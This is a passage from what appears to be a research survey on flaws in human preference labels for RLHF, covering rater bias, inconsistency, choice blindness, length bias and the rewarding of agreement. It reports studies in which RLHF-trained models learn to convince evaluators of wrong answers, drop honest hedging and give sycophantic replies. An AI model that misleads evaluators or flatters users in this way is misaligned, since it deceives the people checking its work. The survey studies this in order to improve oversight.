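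The rerun covered one of the three conditions and did not include human evaluators. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether fixing this would change the result. They report that the original researchers defend the missing information as a deliberate part of the design, because people short of time cannot check a long passage either, but they point out that the original paper never mentions it.

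The dispute affects the evidence about training more than the evidence about raters. The human evaluators had the full passage, and they approved more wrong answers when the arguments were consistent and included plenty of false evidence. The rerun doesn't contradict this. However, the reading task is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to argue this way. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, but think the published effects are probably much too large.

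### Order, anchors and instructions

The layout of a rating task can influence a judgement even when the answers stay the same. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human raters and LLM judges across several languages, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order. Human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Since carelessness can also change a verdict, position probably decided fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. However, raters could decline to pick a winner, and doing so both times counted as consistent.

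Data from ordinary rating work also suggest that answer order has a small effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes one of NVIDIA's public datasets, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer. This was not an experiment, so the cause is uncertain. Raters may have given extra weight to what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The difference is much smaller than the 25–75% position bias that other researchers measured in some LLM judges.

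A developer can deal with position bias by showing each pair of answers in random order. A rater who leans towards the second answer will then sometimes favour the better one and sometimes the worse one, which turns a shared bias into random error. If one model's answers always came second, the same habit would raise that model's scores.

Anchoring is harder to remove by shuffling. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Carsten Eickhoff in which crowd workers judged how relevant items were to a search. Their judgements shifted when they could see other workers' verdicts, and when information about an item arrived in stages. Judging relevance takes less reading than comparing two long answers, so the effect on preference labels could be larger or smaller. But a rating tool that displays an LLM judge's score or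 earlier raters' votes would create similar conditions.

Instructions can change what raters pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores from people who had first gone through a checklist of errors with scores from people who had not. The checklist group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. The researchers interpret this as priming, meaning that the checklist led people to give those errors more weight. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the checklist group supplied both the error marks and the scores, so one person's dislike of an answer could affect both, as it did with the misplaced answers.

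Comparing average scores avoids that problem. No model's average moved by more than 0.13 on the five-point scale, but the top model changed. Falcon 40B led by 0.03 without the checklist, and MPT 30B, which had fewer errors of most kinds, led by 0.11 with it. Differences this small could be due to chance. They would matter mainly when a developer is choosing between two similar models.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites another experiment, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which simple changes to wording or display shifted raters' preferences. Such shifts can be useful. A checklist that makes raters notice false statements may bring their labels closer to what the developer wants, though a badly written one could make them overlook everything not on the list.

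### Reasons for a choice the rater didn't make

Some developers may ask raters to explain their choices, hoping to catch careless work. Wu used a method from psychology to test how far such explanations can be trusted. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

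In Wu's version, 50 people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed participants a new page with one answer presented as their choice and asked why it was better. Four times out of ten, this was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether they had picked A or B.

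Participants did not point out 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure exaggerates how often people were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the participant's written reason explicitly said that this was not the answer they had chosen. Complaints about the answer's quality did not count. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and decided not to object during a paid task.

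The reasons themselves also varied. Wu used language models to work out which answer each one referred to, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the written reason referred to | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the participant pointed out | 18 |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 |
| The answer shown in its place | 42 |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 |

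So in 87 of the 200 cases, the participant either objected or gave a reason that still fitted the real choice. Only 42 reasons clearly adopted the substituted answer. The sample is also small, and the published margin of error, 86–94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, although they came from 50 people and all 18 detections came from 11 of them. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the comparisons may also have been close calls, and people easily forget choices that hardly matter to them.

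The system recorded each participant's choice before the swap, so the swaps did not change any labels. The experiment therefore does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, or that any are, although Wu sometimes describes unnoticed swaps as a source of corrupted training data. Wu's separate experiments on deliberately corrupted labels and on LLM judges also do not measure how often human raters record the wrong choice.

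The experiment does show that a written reason is a poor check on a label. A supervisor who reads "Good response. I like it" cannot tell which answer the rater chose. Developers also cannot reliably find recording errors by showing raters their past choices and waiting for someone to object. Doing so could even cause harm, because in earlier research that Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped face sometimes preferred it in later choices. Wu did not test whether this happens with AI answers.

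### Trained raters and newer models

Most of these experiments used crowd workers and models that are now several years old. Developers also employ trained, supervised raters, and the models of 2026 make fewer obvious mistakes, so some of the findings should apply better than others today.

Answer order should concern a careful developer least, since it is easy to randomize. Choice blindness would probably also be less common with professional rating tools, which Wu acknowledges often keep both answers on the screen, making a swap easier to notice. Vague reasons would probably persist unless a supervisor asked for specifics, because they depend on how much effort people put into writing them.

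Errors of fact are more likely to persist. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated raters, or several raters per answer, would reduce the influence of confident wording, but they did not test this. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had passed a screening round and earned more for correct verdicts, yet they still misjudged 31–43% of the model's answers before RLHF. They had trained on only ten practice items, though, and three minutes was not enough time to read the passage. More time should help when the rater could find the truth by checking. It would help much less on a specialist question where neither the rater nor her supervisor knows the answer, because they may have only the confident tone to judge by.

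Each mistake a newer model makes could be harder to catch. The evaluators caught many wrong answers because the argument contradicted itself or the evidence made no sense. A model that writes better leaves fewer of these clues, whether it learned to write well from RLHF or from something else, so the concern remains despite the faults in the original training code.

But newer models are also right more often, so the total number of bad labels can fall even as each remaining mistake becomes harder to catch. Suppose raters approve 70% of wrong answers. If half of all answers are wrong, raters wrongly approve 35% of all answers. If only 5% are wrong, they wrongly approve 3.5%, and would wrongly approve only 5% even if they missed every mistake. The number of bad labels would fall less if developers mainly sent raters the difficult tasks on which models still fail. The bad labels from those tasks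 would also tend to share a bias towards answers that sound right.

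## How often raters contradict each other and themselves

Outside an experiment, developers seldom have an answer key to check raters against, so they usually check raters against each other. Casper and colleagues give agreement rates of 63% to 77% for early RLHF projects, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins.

### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and every rater picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

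$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 63% then implies an accuracy of about 75%, and a rate of 77% implies about 87%. A majority vote would correct many of the raters' errors. If each rater is right about 75% of the time, a majority of three is right roughly 85% of the time and a majority of five roughly 90%.

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats every pair as equally hard. Raters who were always right on 26% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also agree 63% of the time, but their accuracy would be only 63%.

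Shared bias makes the formula much more misleading. Suppose every rater wrongly prefers the longer answer on the same 20% of pairs, and each makes an independent mistake on 6% of the rest. Accuracy is again about 75%, but raters now agree 91% of the time, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. Majority votes also barely help, since they can't be right on more than 80% of pairs however many raters there are. Training raters to follow the same bad rule could therefore raise agreement while making the labels less accurate.

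The formula also assumes that each pair has a right answer. If two raters disagree because they like different things, their disagreement doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

### How much of the disagreement is taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been published only with the raters' judgements combined. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers in a pair as that rater's preference.

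Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the response pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They can't be compared with the earlier agreement rates, because a larger group has more chances to split. For example, if any two of four independent raters agreed 77% of the time, the four would split on 43% of response pairs.

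The researchers also report a weighted kappa, which measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was low for both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Near-ties cannot explain all of the disagreement, because on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater thought the first answer was significantly better and another thought the second was. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone using it would have seen more agreement than there was among NVIDIA's raters.

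To find out why raters split, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes by hand. A pair could have more than one cause. The main ones, apart from disputes over refusals, were:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
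| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual error or other fault in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In the first answer, the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the second it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, so a rater who chose the first answer did not make a mistake.

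Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error, but their method could hardly have found much rater error. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed, and no category covers raters who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a reason for the disagreement even when the real cause was inattention. The researchers coded only pairs on which raters disagreed, so it is unclear how often the same differences occur where raters agree. They also disagreed among themselves about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

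Whatever causes raters to disagree, a reward model may not reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. It scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.22 points apart when they preferred different answers. The gap was 1.34 points when raters on both sides had strong preferences. RLHF would therefore push a policy towards one side of a real dispute almost as hard as towards an answer that all the raters preferred.

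Training on each individual judgement instead of the combined score did not solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of scores did better. It scored 0.16 higher at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This approach is close to the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

### Second opinions on old labels

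A more direct way to look for mistakes is to have new people judge the same pairs. Yeh, Wang and colleagues did this in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), using part of Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They call a label a mistake when their own annotators can argue that the rejected answer was clearly better.

Few of the disagreements among the new annotators seemed to involve such mistakes. In 37% of cases, the annotators agreed about what was wrong with an answer but not about how serious it was. In 29%, they used different criteria. For instance, one wanted a direct answer and another wanted the model to ask a follow-up question. In 28%, the question was subjective and the prompt included too little information about the user. That leaves about 6% for everything else, including plain mistakes.

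This figure is low mostly because the researchers looked at pairs that new annotators disagreed about. Annotators tend to agree when a label is obviously wrong, so the sample usually excludes such errors. The 6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are mistaken.

In a second group of pairs, the annotators agreed that both answers were bad. In 39% of these pairs both answers gave harmful suggestions, such as how to cheat in an exam, and in 36% both were misleading or irrelevant. These pairs point to a fault in the task itself. The original raters could not reject both answers, so they had to pick one arbitrarily or because of some minor detail, and asking them again more carefully would not have produced a better label.

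Even labels counted as clear mistakes can be debatable. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a user discussing dates with the model says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The rater preferred an answer that offers to help with more games to one that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The researchers count this label as an error because they take the user to be asking for other activities. But "others" could equally mean other board games, which would make the rater right. Zhang and colleagues would have filed the pair under unclear requests.

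*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) checks raters' labels against written principles instead of a second opinion. When principles conflict, a rater has to use discretion. For example, raters comparing answers to a worried patient will choose differently if they disagree about whether accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance matters most. Buyl and colleagues report that raters in the Anthropic data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, frequently used this discretion arbitrarily. That finding depends on which principles the researchers picked, because a rater who seems arbitrary may be following a principle that isn't on their list.

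### Asking the same rater again

Asking the same person a question twice avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no outside standard. Suppose raters repeat their own label 90% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time. If random slips were the only problem, two raters would agree with each other as often as one rater repeats a label, so both rates would be 90%. By the formula above, 90% self-consistency means that about 5% of labels are slips. For agreement between raters to fall to 65%, their underlying preferences would have to differ on about 31% of pairs.

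The remaining difference could come from raters' values, how they read the instructions, or a bias that only some of them have. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of disagreement, separates systematic from random variation for a similar reason: a model can learn only the systematic kind.

Few preference datasets include repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a dataset in which raters in the US scored how harmful prompts were. Both use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used software to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores for the two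 prompts differed by 15 or more points, which they say is more than her ordinary variation.

By this test, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. Neither figure is a true retest rate, and in both datasets some of the raters counted as inconsistent were behaving sensibly.

In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, a rater gave different scores to different text. An appendix meant to confirm the result uses the same similarity threshold and 15-point rule but reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%. The researchers do not explain why this sample is 64 times larger. The rate also stays at 54–55% whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, although raters should become more consistent as the items become more alike. This is probably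 because the larger sample contains many different replies to the same prompt.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts were not equivalent. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asked for days of abuse with descriptions of the injuries. The researchers expected raters to find the second more harmful. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered worse.

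### What the cleaner cases show

Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and these provide better evidence. Across the three, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The rate varied a good deal between pairs:

| Request | Average score for each wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
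| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2, 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2, 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | 79.6, 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two rows have almost the same share of large swings but would affect a reward model differently. Some raters favored one app prompt and some favored the other. One gave 93 to a question from "a security researcher" and 12 to one from a student of penetration testing. These differences cancelled out, leaving the averages about a point apart. With the reactor prompts, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, so adding more raters would preserve the difference. The rater who gave these two prompts 100 and 0 had the same preference as many others, but in an extreme form.

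That leaning is a mistake only if the two prompts are equivalent. The first asks how to override the controls and increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these the same dangerous request, but a single researcher made that decision, and they acknowledge that others might disagree. A rater who knows nothing about reactors might reasonably find the first more alarming.

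PRISM allows a stricter test, because it has 44 cases where the same rater scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another to a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 is another of these cases. The surrounding conversation might explain some of the changes, since a reply can be apt at one point and repetitive at another, but it is hard to see how it could explain these two.

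The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how often, because they selected only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process and one as a real but unsettled opinion. In one of the four failures, a rater gave a reply that only repeated the user's words a score of 47 and later a score of 1.

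These proportions should not be applied to preference data in general. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but one question they used to classify a case was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

Both datasets also differ from the usual preference data, in which raters choose between two answers. A rater who moves from 60 to 80 on a scale counts as inconsistent here but might still choose the same answer. *PluriHarms* acknowledges that its raters judged prompts, not a model's answers, and that they were all English-speaking and based in the US.

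### Consistent raters and harsh raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and that the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Because the inconsistent raters' errors leaned in one direction, they did not cancel out. The researchers conclude that counting all raters equally makes harmful content look more acceptable than it would to consistent raters alone.

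This result uses a different measure of consistency, which doesn't rely on repeated questions. Language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected if her prompts were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means her scores within a theme were no more alike than her scores in general.

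A high ratio can also come from careful rating. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, some asking how to hurt someone and others how to prevent it. A rater who scores all five between 90 and 100 will look consistent, while one who scores the dangerous prompts 90 and the protective ones 20 will look erratic, although she has read them more carefully. The first rater will also have the higher average, which would produce the reported correlation even if every rater were reliable. The data partly fit this explanation, because the ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, as expected if some themes contain a wider mix of prompts.

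The researchers used the same measure to find that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". In their appendix, they report that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't show how these numbers yield 18.6%. With only five voters, some close verdicts would change whichever raters the researchers removed. There is also no answer key for checking whether the new verdicts were better.

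Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested barely predicted a rater's ratio. If the ratio measures reliability, a developer could do little to improve reliability by selecting raters by these traits.

### Replies to the charge of inconsistency

Inattention is a weaker explanation for PluriHarms, whose data excludes people who failed attention checks. But raters who pass a check can still be inattentive on later items. In PRISM, the rater who gave 47 points to a response that repeated the user's own words had probably not read it.

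Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the argument that reward models already allow for noise and could allow for more complicated kinds. If a certain wording raises harm scores by 15 points, a model could in principle subtract them. But the developer would first have to discover the effect, and can't do so from ordinary preference data, which has only one wording per item and one judgement per rater.

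The hardest objection to answer is that RLHF works. It produces models that a great many people find useful, so perhaps averaging over thousands of comparisons removes most of the trouble. This could happen in the way it did with the app prompts, where large individual swings left the average almost unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the inconsistencies may be harmless in typical use, or that models may learn sound patterns despite them. But they add that the human evaluations used to show that RLHF works may contain the same faults as the training data. They did not train a reward model without the suspect ratings, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

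Measuring the retest rate properly would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. For more important datasets, they also recommend rewording some items, because a rater who always reacts to the same alarming word will pass a simple retest.

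## What preference datasets show raters reward

To find a bias that raters share, researchers compare the chosen and rejected answers in thousands of existing labels and look for features that are more common in the chosen ones. Retesting raters measures how much their labels vary, but it doesn't show this kind of bias.

### Measuring the pull of one feature

Simple counts of wins can make raters appear to favor a feature they don't care about. Suppose raters care only about length and pick the longer answer 60% of the time. If, in pairs where only one answer contains a list, that answer is the longer one 80% of the time, it will win 56% of those pairs (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%).

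A regression separates the two by estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. One common version is the Bradley-Terry model with the score gap built up from features:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each $\phi$ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weights, $\alpha$, are the numbers that best fit the labels. In the example, lists would get a weight of zero, because an answer with a list wins 60% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter, the same as an answer without one.

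Suppose agreeing with the user has a weight of 0.24. If two answers are otherwise identical, the one that agrees wins $1/(1+e^{-0.24})$, or 56%, of comparisons. Some studies would report this as an effect of 6 points, the difference from an even split. Others would report 12 points, the difference between the win rates of the agreeing answer (56%) and the other answer (44%). The effect is smaller when one answer is already well ahead. An answer that would win 80% of the time without agreeing with the user would win 84% if it agreed.

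### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on about two dozen features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. Using only these comparisons, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

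No single feature moved an answer's chance of being chosen more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, although an assertive tone had a larger one in some checks. Truthfulness also helped, but GPT-4 can't always identify the true answer, and its mistakes would make the effect of truthfulness look smaller than it is.

The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian would count as agreement. The features included conciseness but not word count, so length could explain part of the effect.

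Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate justified agreement from flattery. They used a language model to grade about 42,000 examples from three datasets. It placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval and judged whether the user's claim was valid. When two answers differed on this scale, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic data and Arena votes, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

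The table shows how these preferences varied with the user's claim. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
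| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits the Anthropic data and Community Alignment better than Arena, where raters favored agreement by the widest margin on invalid moral claims. The margin in Arena also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. The preference for agreement in Arena is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, some categories may contain little more than 100 examples, and the margins don't control for length.

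Sharma and colleagues found that crowd workers usually preferred a reply that corrected a user's misconception to one that argued for it, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The prompts covered 266 misconceptions, and the workers could not look anything up. Each reply defending a misconception was the one that a reward model scored as most persuasive out of 4,096 drafts.

The reward model used for Claude 2 also favored sycophantic replies at times, scoring them above full corrections 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It scored them above corrections with no explanation 95% of the time, though that may have more to do with the missing explanation than with the sycophantic replies' agreement. When it picked the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured went down.

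### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF is due to answer length. They trained reward models and then policies on three datasets, and grouped the answers from before and after RLHF by length. If RLHF had improved the answers in other ways, scores should have risen within each group.

| Dataset and source of labels | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of the score gain not due to length |
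|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, users' upvotes | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, automatic labels | 59, 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to general questions, nearly all the gain from RLHF came from longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after RLHF were of similar length. In a version with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share from other changes was 15%.

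The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. LLM judges made these comparisons and may themselves favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight drafts from the starting model also produced longer answers, yet these won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented padding, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

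The labels leaned only slightly towards longer answers in all three datasets, yet on WebGPT the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage removed the correlation but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The raters may well have had other reasons for their choices, but this reward model learned little from those choices apart from length.

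### Features found without a list

Researchers who choose the features in advance can find only the biases they already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two texts into a few recurring parts. They trained one on each of seven datasets. Each autoencoder had 32 possible features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a second one checked the descriptions against other pairs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate each feature's effect, holding the difference in word count fixed.

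These features predicted labels about two thirds as well as a trained reward model, measured by improvement over guessing. Some of the effects appear below, each given as a response's win rate when it has the feature minus its win rate when its rival has it.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
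| Anthropic data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Raters in most datasets liked direct answers and visible structure, but other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in the Anthropic data. Developers often train reward models on a mixture of such datasets, so the training data may contain contradictory preferences.

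Arena voters' dislike of refusals could make a model less safe. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had properly refused a toxic request and voters overwhelmingly chose the other. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and retrained a small reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%), and its other abilities did not get worse.

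The penalty for uncertainty is consistent with an earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which reported that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and traced overconfidence in language models partly to RLHF. The 14 points in the table may overstate this bias, because the feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and a rater can reasonably mark down an answer that avoids the question.

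Raters who dislike hedged answers can end up choosing more accurate ones, even if they know nothing about the subject. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence in words, confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Raters' dislike of hedging becomes a problem when a model learns to stop hedging without becoming more accurate. In another experiment by the same team, people saw only the opening words of an answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty, but looked up about 90% of hedged answers. A model that stops hedging therefore removes a warning that makes people check.

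### Familiar text

Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over equally good but unusual text, could make a model's writing more uniform. The main evidence comes from the 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness. But these answers can still differ in other ways, and familiar phrasing may also be easier to read.

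RLHF would strengthen even a mild bias of this kind. If an answer's score rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of its log-probability under the reference model, the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Suppose that model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, raters would prefer the more familiar joke only 55% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would tell it 92% of the time. A stronger penalty limits the effect but can't reverse it, because the exponent never falls below 1.

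However, preference labels may not be the main reason models write predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training and had each version write short stories. After the models learned to imitate example answers, their stories became 9% and 25% less surprising, as measured with a base model from the other family. Later training on preference labels with DPO made the stories no more predictable on this measure, though it did make them more familiar by the standards of the models' own families. Skobelev and colleagues cite other research in which the largest loss of variety came at different stages for different models.

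Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked the models to judge stories. Training increased their preference for the more predictable of two stories by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The test used only ten story prompts and no human raters, so it doesn't rule out typicality bias in people, but it gives no sign that these models had learned a strong one.

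Verbalized Sampling is a way of asking a model for variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested the method and found that it did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, asking for many answers at once.

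### What patterns in the labels can hide

A feature can lower an answer's win rate even if raters don't dislike the feature itself. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues concluded from the pairs that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalize the topic even when it is relevant, because a model can learn from features that correlate with raters' choices without causing them.

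Raters can also choose only between the answers they see. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. But in Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in content, with some giving practical steps and others advice on attitude. If both answers in every pair are secular, the labels can't show whether raters would have preferred a religious one.

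An average can hide a minority of raters with the opposite preference. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

The labels in a preference dataset may come from sources other than raters. Only one of the three datasets in the length study had labels from hired raters. The reward model for Claude 2 learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from an AI model's judgements. A bias in such a reward model could therefore come from the human labels, the AI labels or the way the reward model learned from them.

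### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with the problem of hidden quality by rewriting answers. They studied five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, including praise for the user's question
- vagueness, or many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

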